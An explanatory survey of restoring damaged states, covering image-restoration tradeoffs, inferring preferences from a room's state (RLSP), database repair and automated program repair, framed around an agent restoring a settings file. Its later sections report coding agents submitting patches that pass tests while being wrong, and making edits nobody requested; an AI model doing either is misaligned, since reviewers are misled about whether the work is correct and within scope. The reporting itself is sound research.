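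$$E[(\hat{x}-x)^2 \mid o] = E[(\hat{x}-\mu)^2 \mid o] + E[(x-\mu)^2 \mid o] = 2V$$

Sampling restores each possible state about as often as it occurs among the originals, an advantage that appears only over many restorations. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) gives the example of a hidden number that is −1, 0 or 1, which an observer sees with random noise added. The average can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it is usually a value the original never takes. The most probable value is always a possible one, but a method that picks it will never restore 0 if 0 is rare enough. At the paper's noise level, that happens when 0 makes up a fifth of the originals and −1 and 1 are equally common.

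They found the same problem when they mixed some blank squares into a set of pictures of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, averaging gave blurred digits, while choosing the most probable picture gave more and more blanks. The blanks were all identical, so a blank was the most common single picture even though most of the pictures were digits. Similarly, an agent that restored a hundred databases with the posterior in the table would write 5432 in all of them. It would get about 60 right, but none of the restored databases would have an unusual port, although about 40 originally did.

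### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is general. They define *distortion* as the average difference between restorations and originals, using squared error or any other measure. They define *perceptual quality* by how closely the distribution of restored pictures matches that of genuine ones. If the match is perfect, no observer can tell a restored picture from a genuine one better than chance. A program could achieve this without using its input, by returning a random photograph, so a perfectly realistic restoration can still get everything about the original wrong.

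The perception-distortion function gives the best realism available at each level of accuracy:

$$P(D) = \min\; d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \le D$$

Here $X$ is the original, $\hat{X}$ the restoration, $\Delta$ the chosen measure of distortion, and $d$ the distance between the two distributions, where 0 means perfect realism. The minimum is taken over every possible restoration method. Blau and Michaeli proved that $P(D)$ never rises as the permitted distortion $D$ grows, and that the curve is convex for most standard choices of $d$. A method near the curve can therefore reduce distortion only by losing realism, or the reverse, and the closer it gets to the best possible value of one, the more of the other it loses for each further gain. When they plotted 16 programs for enlarging photographs, none combined low distortion with high realism on any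 of the six distortion measures they tried.

They also showed that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, because sampling from the posterior achieves it at exactly that cost. Often there is a cheaper way. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) derived the exact curve for squared error and a standard measure of distance between distributions. As *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) states the result:

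$$D(P) = D^* + \big(\max\{P^* - P,\, 0\}\big)^2$$

$D^*$ is the minimum squared error, $P^*$ is how far the posterior averages are from realistic, and $P$ is how far from realistic the restorations may be. If the restorations must be perfectly realistic, $P = 0$ and the lowest possible squared error is $D^* + (P^*)^2$. Suppose the original is a single normally distributed number with variance 1, hidden by noise of the same variance. The minimum squared error is then 0.5 and posterior sampling has an error of 1, but the formula gives about 0.59 for perfect realism. A method can reach 0.59 by scaling up the posterior average until the restorations vary as much as the originals.

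Cohen and colleagues proved that perfect realism entails at least twice the inherent uncertainty. This looks like the opposite of Blau and Michaeli's result, but the two are compatible because Cohen and colleagues set a stricter standard for realism. Blau and Michaeli only require the restorations to look right as a collection, while Cohen and colleagues require them to have the right distribution for each damaged picture separately, which amounts to sampling from the posterior.

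### Convincing restorations that are false

A restored image can look realistic and still be wrong, and recent image restorers often produce such results. *Mapping License Plate Recoverability Under Extreme Viewing Angles for Opportunistic Urban Sensing* (Adamenko, Ben Aharon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of program for restoring images of number plates seen at steep angles. Direct programs are trained to match the original image, while generative programs learn to produce realistic images. On one set of Brazilian plates, plate-reading software got 63.2% of the plates entirely right without restoration, 86.1% after the best direct program, and only 53.6% after a generative program.

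The generative programs tended to replace unclear digits with sharp, plausible, wrong ones. When the direct programs failed, they more often left a blur, which a confidence check can catch. But in the hardest example Adamenko and colleagues show, all five programs got the first digit wrong.

Standard quality scores do little to reveal such errors. In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) shrank 90 photographs and enlarged them again with six generative programs, then asked 200 people to compare the 540 results with the originals and rate how much content had been invented, altered or lost. A widely used score calculated without the original had a correlation of about zero with these ratings. Scores that compare the picture with its original did little better, and the highest correlation for any existing score was about 0.3. The researchers' own score, which compares an AI model's answers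 to detailed questions about both pictures, reached about 0.6. *Hallucination Score* (2025), an earlier study of programs that enlarge photographs, also found significant invented detail that traditional measures often fail to detect.

These better scores need the original, which a restoration agent doesn't have. *HalluGen* (2025) generates artificial examples of false detail and uses them to train detectors that need only the restored picture. Artificial examples are useful partly because experts who label real ones often disagree. Such a detector might catch an implausible detail, but the hard limit still applies when the false version is as plausible as the true one.

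Restoration can also alter parts of the original that were undamaged. *Think Before You Restore* (2026) shows generative programs altering intact strokes while repairing historical Manchu manuscripts. In tests on archival film, *OmniVR* (2026) kept faces more recognisable than an older program did, but 6% of frames still fell below a typical threshold for recognising the face as the same person. An agent that rewrites a whole settings file from general knowledge could similarly change a surviving `timeout = 300` to a more common value, so it is safer to write only the missing line.

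A settings file also can't show uncertainty the way a blurred image can. The number 5432 looks the same whether the agent copied it from a backup or guessed it with 60% confidence. The user can only tell the difference if the agent reports where the value came from and how sure it is.

### When the damage model is wrong

All these probabilities depend on the damage model, which the agent usually has to guess. So far, the agent has assumed that the port line's disappearance had nothing to do with its value. Suppose instead that a clean-up tool deleted it, and that the tool mainly removes lines that repeat a default. If it would delete the line with probability 0.9 when the port is 5432 and 0.1 otherwise, the posterior for 5432 rises from 60% to 93%. If the tool mainly removes unusual values, with the two probabilities swapped, 5432 falls to 14% and 5433 becomes the most likely value at 64%.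 Only the damage model differs between the two cases, so finding out why the line disappeared may help the agent more than another log would.

More evidence does not correct a wrong damage model and can make the error worse. Suppose the company runs a second database server on every machine, so that server appears in the logs whatever the lost port was. Such logs carry no information about the port, and the agent should stay 75% confident that it was 5432. If the agent keeps using likelihoods of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5 and finds ten such logs, it will be over 99% sure that the port was 5433.

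An agent can also leave the true original off its list. If the port was 7000, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to it, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. The agent may still notice the problem by checking $P(o)$, the denominator that the proportional form leaves out, which is the overall probability of the evidence under all the candidates together. A script that connects to port 7000 would be very improbable under each of the three ports, so $P(o)$ would be low too. An unexpectedly low $P(o)$ should make the agent look for candidates it has missed.

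The number-plate results also depend on a damage model. None of the real photographs showed a plate at an angle of 60 degrees or more, so Adamenko and colleagues created the steeper views by warping real plates with software, and they trained the restorers on images made the same way. Their simulation does not cover dirt, motion blur or poor light, so a program could do well in the test and still fail on a muddy plate. They say that their limits on readable angles are specific to the benchmark.

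### How people reconstruct the past

People often infer past events from physical evidence, apparently in a similar way. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, using still pictures of small artificial worlds. In one, somebody was spelling a word with lettered blocks when a fire alarm made them leave. Participants judged from the unfinished stacks which blocks the person had touched. In others, participants saw a figure on a grid, sometimes with locked doors and keys, and judged which gem it was heading for.

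The researchers compared the answers with a Bayesian model that adds up the probabilities of the histories that could have led to the picture. An earlier version simulated histories forwards from possible starting points and discarded those that did not pass through the observed scene. It discarded nearly all of them, so it needed over 300,000 simulations per goal even on a seven-by-seven grid. Chandra and colleagues instead worked backwards from the picture, choosing earlier states that would probably have led to the present one, and got comparable results with ten simulations. They borrowed the technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most light from a lamp never reaches it.

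The judgements of 200 participants correlated strongly with the model's, which suggests that people weigh possible pasts roughly as Bayes' rule would. Chandra and colleagues cite other studies in which even children draw conclusions from evidence someone left behind. But the experiment compared participants' answers with a model's, not with a true history, so it doesn't show that people are good at recovering what really happened. The artificial worlds also had simple rules, such as figures taking efficient routes to their goals. Somebody restoring a damaged settings file needs comparable knowledge of how people and programs edit such files.

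Chandra and colleagues' model allows histories of any length. They note that the method of Shah and colleagues, which infers a person's preferences from the state of a room, is highly sensitive to the assumed length of time the person spent acting there. The length of the history also matters for the settings file, because an agent that looks only at the last hour of edits would miss a port change from the previous week.

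## Inferring what people wanted from the state they left

Even a perfect copy of the 09:00 settings file has the wrong timeout, so under the intended reading an agent also has to infer what the owner wanted. People often infer what others wanted from how a place looks. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of walking into a room and finding an elaborate house of cards. Visitors know not to knock it down, even if they have never seen one before, because someone must have built it and nobody would take that much trouble without caring about the result.

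Shah and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). By the time a robot arrives in a home, the people who live there have arranged it to suit themselves, so the home carries information about preferences they would never think to mention. In the standard example, Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase that stands in the shortest path. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

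### How the algorithm works

RLSP is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from somebody's behaviour. Such algorithms usually work from a record of the behaviour itself, but RLSP uses only the final state of the room.

Let $x_0$ be the room when Alice starts to act and $x_T$ the room $T$ steps later, when the robot first sees it. The designer chooses a list of features $\phi(x)$, such as the number of broken vases or whether someone is standing on a carpet. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\theta \cdot \phi(x)$, and the robot has to find the weights $\theta$. The robot already has a model of how the room works, for example that stepping on a vase breaks it.

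The robot also needs a model of Alice, who is a good planner but not a perfect one. She chooses action $a$ in room $x$ with probability

$$\pi_t(a \mid x, \theta) \;\propto\; \exp\big(Q_t(x, a; \theta)\big)$$

where $Q_t$ is roughly the total reward she can expect after taking that action. If two routes are about equally good, her choice is close to random, and if one is much better, she nearly always takes it. The probability of finding the room as it is now comes from adding up every history that could have produced it:

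$$p(x_T \mid \theta) = \sum_{x_0, a_0, \ldots, x_{T-1}, a_{T-1}} P(x_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid x_t, \theta)\, P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$$

This sum is like the one over damage and later events in the basic model, with Alice's choices driving the changes. An intact vase would be surprising if $\theta$ put no penalty on broken vases, because many histories would then end with a broken one, while most histories end with the vase intact if there is a penalty. The robot learns little about what she thinks of carpets, because the room looks the same at the end whether or not she walked on them.

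RLSP starts with a guess at the weights and improves it by gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes that raise the probability of the observed room. If the robot knew the true history, it would raise the weights of features that turn up more in that history than the current guess predicts, and lower the weights of those that turn up less. Since it doesn't know the history, it computes this change for every history that ends in the observed room and averages the results, counting each in proportion to its history's probability given the room and the current guess. A prior keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Shah and colleagues also tried estimating the whole range of plausible weights, which would show the robot what it was unsure about, but this was slower and noisier and they didn't pursue it.

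The inferred reward isn't much use alone. Because the algorithm assumes that Alice was steering towards the room it sees, it will very likely rate that room as the best one possible, and a robot following it would just stand there. So Shah and colleagues add the reward for the stated task:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

$\theta_{\text{spec}}$ encodes the instruction and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The two parts conflict because the inferred reward favours leaving things alone, while the instruction usually calls for a change. The paper also tests using the instruction as a prior over Alice's preferences, which looks more principled. This has the same problem, because people ask robots to do what they haven't already done themselves, so the instruction predictably differs from the preferences that shaped the room. The two methods performed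 about equally well. The paper suggests that a robot might do better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants.

A restoration request is an extreme case of this conflict, because a user who says "put it back" is asking the agent to change the state that the inferred reward rates highest.

### Tests in small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms divided into squares. In nearly every test, the robot's instruction left out something Alice cared about. They compared a robot using RLSP with one that only followed the instruction, one that was penalized for any change in the features, and one that was penalized for making states harder to reach, a method called relative reachability.

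| Method | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty for any change | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Only if the penalty is small | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Only if the penalty is small | Fails | Succeeds |
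| RLSP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that was penalized for any change broke the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, because no preference about it helped to explain the state of the room.

In the apple world, the robot had no instruction. The basket was empty when Alice began and held two apples when the robot arrived. The robot using RLSP inferred that she wanted apples picked and kept picking them, while the penalised robots had no reason to. Shah and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, because a robot might pursue a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

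The battery environment tests whether a robot can tell a welcome side effect from a bad one. The train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery, and used batteries can't be replaced. Alice has already used one of the two batteries. In the hard version, the instruction mentions only the purple door, not the train. Both penalties count using up the last battery as harm, so robots trained with them let the train stop. RLSP instead inferred that keeping the train running was worth using a battery for.

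RLSP failed on the far-away vase. Alice had no reason to go near it, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it on the way to its goal. The penalties do better here because they don't depend on what Alice did.

In those runs the robot knew how the room had looked when Alice started. A real robot usually won't know this, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally probable. The inferred penalty for broken vases became smaller, because in many of the possible histories Alice never came near one. The robot still behaved well, and it now avoided the far-away vase too. Alice might have started at the purple door, and the vase stood on her shortest route from there, so she must have gone round it. The robot did better without knowing the starting state because it no longer relied on a handful of histories.

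A wrong value of $T$ did more harm. If the robot assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, it learns very little, because those actions could have served almost any goal. If it assumes too long a period, it becomes more confident about what to avoid, since the vase has survived for longer, but it gets worse at inferring tasks. For example, if Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, the robot infers that she isn't very keen on apples. In the battery world, a 100-step history makes sense only if Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which hardly any preference would explain. Even then, the robot did about as well as if it had followed the instruction alone.

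All of these results come from tiny worlds with known rules and hand-picked features. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this and call the assumptions unrealistic.

### Running the past backwards

Adding up every possible history is infeasible in a larger world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the full sum with a sample of likely histories. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action led to the present state and another to predict the state before that action. It alternates between the two to build a history backward, one step at a time. A further network learns the features, so researchers don't have to choose them by hand.

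Deep RLSP then compares two sets of simulations. It runs backwards from the observed state, and from wherever those histories begin it runs forwards again, with a simulated person who follows the current guess at the reward. The change in the weights is the difference between the features in the two sets:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; E\Big[\sum_t \phi(x_t)\Big]_{\text{backward}} - E\Big[\sum_t \phi(x_t)\Big]_{\text{forward}}$$

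Suppose the current guess is that Alice likes breaking vases. The forward runs will then contain many broken vases, but the backward runs have to end in the room as it is, with the vase intact. The update makes broken vases less rewarding, and learning stops once the forward and backward runs agree.

The main tests used robots in a physics simulator, and in each case Deep RLSP was given only one or a few states from a robot that already had some skill. From a single state of a "cheetah" running forwards, it learned to run with an average score of 4,591, against 13,236 for a robot trained on the true reward. A much cruder method, which ignored history and rewarded the robot for resembling the observed state, scored 6,466 for running forwards. For running backwards it scored 12,443, against 5,730 for Deep RLSP. A single state of a running cheetah apparently makes the goal obvious without any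 reasoning about the past.

Inferring the history behind a state mattered more for less obvious skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned a wobbly but recognisable version of balancing on the front leg, while the cruder methods learned nothing like it. Jumping was harder, and Deep RLSP came close to the original behaviour only with 50 states. A "state" here includes how fast each joint is moving, so it contains more information than a photograph.

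The inverse models are the weak point because their small errors build up with every step back. Lindner and colleagues stopped at ten steps, and results got worse when they tried up to 30. The method also assumes that one person shaped the state, and it relied on an accurate simulator for the forward runs. Even a perfect version would have trouble inferring some preferences. Lindner and colleagues point out that if Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, it would be hard to infer how clean he would like it to be.

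There seems to be little direct follow-up. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) included the idea in a general theory of human feedback, where the state a robot finds counts as one kind of evidence alongside explicit rewards and punishments. Chandra and colleagues dropped the assumption that Alice had finished her task. That matters for restoration because damage often interrupts work, and an unfinished job looks quite different from a result somebody was happy with. Their method still has to check every possible goal in turn.

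Other researchers have tried to infer unstated preferences from demonstrations. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether a preference inferred in one room holds in another. When the room changed, the score of Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro on a test of whole action sequences fell from 68.2 to 52.1, so part of what the model learned was evidently about the room rather than the person.

### When the vase is already broken

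Apart from the spent battery, Shah and colleagues' worlds were all in good order when the robot arrived. A small calculation shows what may happen when a world is not in good order.

Suppose a robot starts with a 50% belief that the owner cares about a vase. The vase has a 0.01 chance of breaking at each step if the owner cares and a 0.10 chance if the owner doesn't. The robot finds it intact after 20 steps. The probability of the vase surviving that long is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ if the owner cares and $0.90^{20} \approx 0.12$ if not. The posterior probability that the owner cares is therefore 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12), or about 87%.

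The same model applies when the robot finds the vase in pieces. The probability of a broken vase is 0.18 if the owner cared about it and 0.88 if not, so the posterior probability that the owner cared is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.88), or about 17%. The robot can't distinguish an owner who loved the vase and lost it to an earthquake from one who never cared, so it would have little reason to mend the vase.

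The arithmetic is right. If carelessness were the only way vases got broken, most broken vases would belong to careless people. But RLSP assumes that people's preferences shaped the state it observes, and damage is something people caused by mistake or didn't cause at all. So the method is probably least reliable about the damage a restoration agent has been asked to fix. This is an inference from the assumption, since Shah and colleagues did not test a room damaged by accident. The house of cards suggests the same thing, because once it has fallen, nobody could tell from the heap how much work went into it.

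The user's request makes up for some of this. Someone who asks for the vase back cares about it, whatever the agent infers from the pieces. But requests are short, and the agent still has to guess about everything they leave out.

The noon settings file has all of these problems in three lines. Because the port line is missing, it looks as if nobody wanted it. `retries = 3` could hardly have appeared by chance, so the method is right to treat it as deliberate, and should generally be good at recognising later work. `timeout = 300` has been there since before 09:00 and anyone could have changed it in seconds, so the method would conclude that people are happy with it. In fact it is a typing error nobody has noticed, and like Bob's mess, it shows what people have put up with rather than what they wanted.

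It also matters how long people have had to repair the damage. The absence of a port line means very little after two hours, but after a year in which the owner edited the file every week, it is fairly good evidence that nobody needed the line.

### Trying to get the preference back

The same numbers can show how much various remedies help. None of these figures come from an experiment.

| What the robot knows | Chance that the owner cares |
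|---|---|
| Vase intact after 20 steps | 87% |
| Vase broken, no accident considered | 17% |
| Vase broken, 50% chance of an accident during the 20 steps | 39% |
| Vase broken by a known accident after 10 steps | 72% |
| Vase broken by a known accident after 20 steps | 87% |
| Vase broken, one similar vase intact | 58% |
| Vase broken, two similar vases intact | 90% |
| Photograph shows it intact after 20 steps, broken one step later, no accident considered | 40% |

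Allowing for the possibility of an accident unrelated to the owner raises the estimated probability that the owner is careful from 17% to 39%. It can't raise it past 50%, however common accidents are, because a broken vase is still at least as likely with a careless owner. Knowing what broke the vase and when helps much more, because the robot can then ignore the breakage and count the steps the vase survived beforehand. For the settings file, a log entry showing that an agent deleted the port line at 10:00 provides this information, so the agent restoring the file can treat the line as something people had been content to keep until then. An agent repairing its own damage is in the best position, provided it kept a record of what it did.

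Undamaged surroundings help a lot in the table only because of two generous assumptions, that the owner feels the same way about every vase and that the vases faced similar risks independently of one another. If the broken vase stood in the hall where the children play, the others are weaker evidence about it. Surroundings are also better evidence of a general attitude than of a particular fact. If the same people always specify a port in their other settings files, this file should probably have one too, but the agent still doesn't know which port.

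An older record shows what in particular was there, but not whether anyone wanted it there. In the table, the photograph brings the probability only to 40%, because the robot still blames the owner for the breakage one step later. If the robot also knows the breakage was an accident, the probability returns to 87%.

### Tidying by custom

Household robots face a version of this problem whenever they tidy up. If a robot finds a toy on the stairs and has never seen it anywhere else, it can infer little from the mess about where the toy belongs. Most tidying systems therefore learn people's preferences from other sources.

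*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) asked 372 people where they would expect to find everyday objects in a tidy house and in an untidy one. A place counted as correct if more than half of the people asked about an object expected it there in a tidy house. A robot then entered a simulated house where three to five objects were misplaced, without being told which. The paper's system, which used a language model's knowledge of ordinary habits, put 30% of objects in a correct place when they were of kinds it had trained on and 23% when they were new. These numbers are low partly because the robot had to explore the house and find the objects as well as place them. The majority also decided what was correct, and people disagreed a good deal about where to put fruit, medicines and packaged food.

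Sarch and colleagues made their mess by pushing and dropping objects at random, so the objects' positions gave no evidence of what anyone wanted. Their robot, TIDEE, instead used what it had learned from tidy houses to judge each object by its appearance and by what stood near it. This combines two of the remedies, since the robot assumes an accident and examines the surroundings. Its owner can also correct it by saying, for example, that the alarm clock belongs on the bed stand.

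Custom only partly predicts where people put things, because they have several reasons for their choices. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) sorts these reasons into practical use of space, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. A robot can learn which things belong together and what counts as common sense from other people's houses, but it seems to need evidence from the particular household to learn habits.

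In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) tested a system that infers where a person would put objects from that person's earlier arrangements and from the objects already in place. They had 72 people each arrange six sets of objects in a simulated fridge, pantry or similar space. The system was given five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and had to place the remaining objects. It put 59% of them where the person had. A system that used only one earlier arrangement got 44% right, and one that used only the objects already in place got 37%. Using both sources seems to work better, but the systems also differed in other ways, including how many earlier arrangements they used.

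However, their system also treated stray objects as evidence of what people wanted. If someone had once left a coffee mug in the fridge, the system could infer that the person preferred it there. A robot that relies on an old record will reproduce any damage or mistakes the record contains.

The surroundings can be wrong too. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, note that earlier methods typically assume the rest of the room is in order. They tested their system with one of five visible objects, or two of ten, in the wrong place. Its accuracy fell only from 32.7% to 32.4% in one case and from 35.9% to 35.4% in the other. This is mildly encouraging, but the system was already wrong about most objects, so it may not have been using the surroundings much. The test also used households and preferences invented by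 a language model. After a burst pipe or a bad software update, far more than a fifth of the surroundings may be wrong.

Collin and Ayub also let the robot leave an object unplaced, which earlier systems generally did not allow. The robot correctly left 47% of the objects that didn't belong in the room unplaced, compared with 22% for a system that relied on a language model alone. An agent repairing a settings file could benefit from the same option, since leaving out a line it knows nothing about may be better than inventing one.

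*RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, avoids most of the guessing about what people want by giving the robot a written household memory of where belongings go and how to sort the rubbish. The robot must also leave alone anything already in its place. In one task, Emma is going out to work, and the memory lists what she needs to take, including her wallet and power bank. The robot still has to find everything on the list and work out what is missing from her bag.

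## Repairing code and data when no good copy survives

Someone repairing a corrupted database or a faulty program usually has only a few rules that the correct version must obey, whereas the robot packing Emma's bag has a list to check its work against. Suppose the service in the running example won't start unless its settings file contains exactly one port line, with a number from 1 to 65,535. The noon file has no port line, and adding one with any of those 65,535 numbers would satisfy the rule.

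### The smallest repair of a database

Database designers write such rules down as integrity constraints, which are conditions that every valid version of the data must meet. A payroll table might require each name to have only one salary, for instance. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, worked out which answers one can still trust when a database breaks its constraints. They did this by considering all the ways of repairing it. Let $J$ be the damaged database and $I$ a candidate repair. The difference between them is the set of rows that appear in one but not the other:

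$$\Delta(I, J) = (I \setminus J) \cup (J \setminus I)$$

$I$ is a minimal repair if it meets every constraint and no other valid database can be produced by making only some of the same changes. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases*, a later paper by the same three researchers, gives a small example.

| Name | Salary |
|---|---|
| V. Smith | 5000 |
| V. Smith | 8000 |
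| P. Jones | 3000 |
| M. Stone | 7000 |

Deleting either of Smith's rows makes the table valid. Deleting both also does, but that isn't a minimal repair, because one deletion is enough. So there are two minimal repairs of equal size, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Arenas and his co-authors accept an answer only if it holds in every minimal repair, rather than choosing one repair. Jones earns 3000 in both repairs. Smith's salary differs between them, but it is more than 4000 in each. This is a sensible way to use a damaged table, but it doesn't repair it. Listing the repairs also quickly becomes impractical, since ten conflicts like Smith's allow 1,024 of them.

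*Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases* compares this definition with a stricter one that keeps only the repairs with the fewest changes. Suppose a third row, from another department, also gives Smith's salary as 5000. The conflict can be repaired by deleting either the 8000 row or both 5000 rows. Both repairs are minimal in the 1999 sense, because neither set of deletions contains the other, but only the first meets the stricter definition, since it takes one change instead of two. Counting changes therefore works like a majority vote. The vote is unreliable if a clerk copied the second 5000 from the first, because the two rows are then not independent evidence. An agent makes the same mistake when it treats a backup of a log as a second log.

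A minimal repair guarantees that the table passes its checks and that nothing changed unnecessarily, but the surviving row may not be the true one.

### Choosing the likelier repair

De Sa, Ilyas and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Framework for Probabilistic Unclean Databases*, treat the damaged database as a distorted copy of an intended one. They use Bayes' rule, with a prior over clean databases and a damage model, to find the most probable intended database. Suppose Smith has two salary rows, 5000 and 8000, and one is stray, so either repair deletes one row. People in Smith's job earn 5000 with probability 0.30 and 8000 with probability 0.02. If a stray row is equally likely to show either amount, 5000 is fifteen times as probable as 8000, and the agent should be about 94% sure of it. Now suppose stray rows usually come from last year's payroll, which lists Smith at 5000, so that a stray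 5000 is fifty times as likely as a stray 8000. The odds of 5000 to 8000 being correct are then 0.30 × 1 to 0.02 × 50, so 8000 is the better answer, at about 77%.

De Sa and colleagues also proved when the smallest repair and the likeliest one coincide. Take the case where errors only add rows and the constraints are close to absolute. The most probable intended database is then the valid one with the lowest total cost of deletions, where deleting row $i$ costs

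$$w(i) = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{clean data contain } i)}{\Pr(\text{clean data omit } i)\,\Pr(\text{an error inserts } i)}$$

A repair that minimises the number of deletions gives every row the same weight, which in effect treats all rows as equally trustworthy. In real data they rarely are.

Constraints can also be weak. Two people are unlikely to share a first and last name, but it's possible. If the payroll covers two V. Smiths, the most probable intended table keeps both rows, and an agent that strictly enforced the rule would wrongly delete one person's salary. De Sa and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a program can learn both models, which supply these probabilities, from a single damaged database without any clean examples.

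*HoloClean* (Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier working system built on this idea. Its motivating example uses Chicago food inspection records, which were typed up from inspectors' forms. Four records describe one restaurant on South Morgan Street. Two give its zip code as 60608 and two as 60609, and one of the 60608 records also misspells the city as "Cicago" and has the wrong business name. Changing only the zip code in the other 60608 record to 60609 removes every violation of the constraints, but it is the wrong repair because an address listing gives 60608. The correct repair changes four cells: two zip codes, the city and the business name.

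HoloClean gives each candidate value for a doubtful cell a probability based on the constraints, how often values occur together elsewhere in the data, and any outside listings. It still prefers small changes, but only as a prior that other evidence can outweigh. It uses the cells that look clean to learn how much weight to give most of these signals. Rekatsinas and colleagues compared HoloClean with an earlier program that relied only on constraints and small changes, measuring precision as the share of a program's changes that were correct.

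| Data | Precision, constraints and small changes | Precision, HoloClean |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Flights | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Food inspections | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Physicians | 0.52 | 0.93 |

The flight data came from websites that contradicted one another, and most of the cells were wrong, so a method that relied on the majority made no correct repairs. HoloClean did better because it had data on which website supplied each row and could estimate how reliable each website was. It still left about a third of the errors uncorrected.

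The inspection table never had a clean version, because the errors were introduced when it was first typed. Restoring even a perfect backup of that first table would have brought them back. HoloClean instead estimates what the inspectors meant to record, which is the intended reading. It gives each estimate a probability, so a person can check the doubtful ones first.

### Tests as a stand-in for intentions

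Programmers seldom have a full description of what a program should do. They have tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and checks the result. For the billing program that prints wrong totals, one test might check that two items at 10 euros, with 20% tax, come to 24 euros. If the legal tax rate for books is 5%, a patch that adds 20% to everything is wrong, but it will still pass unless some test includes a book.

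Researchers in automatic program repair were measuring this problem by 2015. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites two studies from that year. Smith, Barr and colleagues called the problem overfitting, and Qi, Long and colleagues distinguished plausible patches, which pass the tests, from correct ones. That distinction still holds, but the error rates are only of historical interest because the repair tools of that time were far weaker than today's agents.

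Recent measurements mostly use SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source projects, or its 500-issue subset, SWE-bench Verified. The agent sees the issue and the code, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reviews two checks of such results. In the older check, 12.75% of the patches by an agent using GPT-4 were incorrect but passed anyway. In the other, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. The checks used different tasks and denominators, so they don't establish a trend.

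*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 tasks and examined 100 agent patches that had passed the old tests but failed the new ones. The logic was wrong in 47% of these patches. Another 35% fixed the main case but missed edge conditions, as in the bookseller's tax example.

Stricter tests can also reject correct fixes. When the researchers inspected their strengthened tests by hand, they found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required some peculiarity of the developer's own patch, so a different but correct fix would have failed. They corrected those tests before reporting results. Agents face the same problem when they write their own tests during a repair. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones, using 82,579 candidate patches for 619 tasks, and concludes that a reliable set of tests must accept correct patches as well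 as reject wrong ones.

In most of these tasks, the code never behaved the way the issue describes, so the agent has to infer what the developers intended. Passing the checks doesn't prove that it inferred this correctly. A bug introduced by an update is easier to fix because the old version shows how the program used to behave.

### Edits the repair did not need

A patch can fix a fault and also make changes that nobody asked for. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) cites a study in which project maintainers would have declined about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Maintainers decline patches for many reasons, so that figure is not an error rate. Goel and colleagues wanted to know how much of a passing patch the repair needed.

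The researchers illustrate their method with a function, `parse_date`, that raises an error on an empty string when it should return nothing. The agent's patch has four blocks of changed lines: the fix, an extra type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. The researchers undo one block at a time and rerun the tests. Only undoing the fix makes a test fail, so the other three blocks count as unneeded.

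The researchers applied this to 6,728 successful patches that 18 models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Judged by the tests alone, 3,987 blocks of code were unneeded, but such a block may still do something useful that no test covers. The researchers therefore had a language model write short scripts, or probes, that called the changed code. They ran these on the agent's full patch, the patch without the block, and the developer's own fix. The probes covered 3,559 of the blocks.

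| What the probes showed when the block was removed | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Behaviour changed, and the developer's fix behaves like the full patch | 35.5% |
| Behaviour changed, and the developer's fix behaves like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Behaviour changed, with a mixed match or none | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 11.5% |

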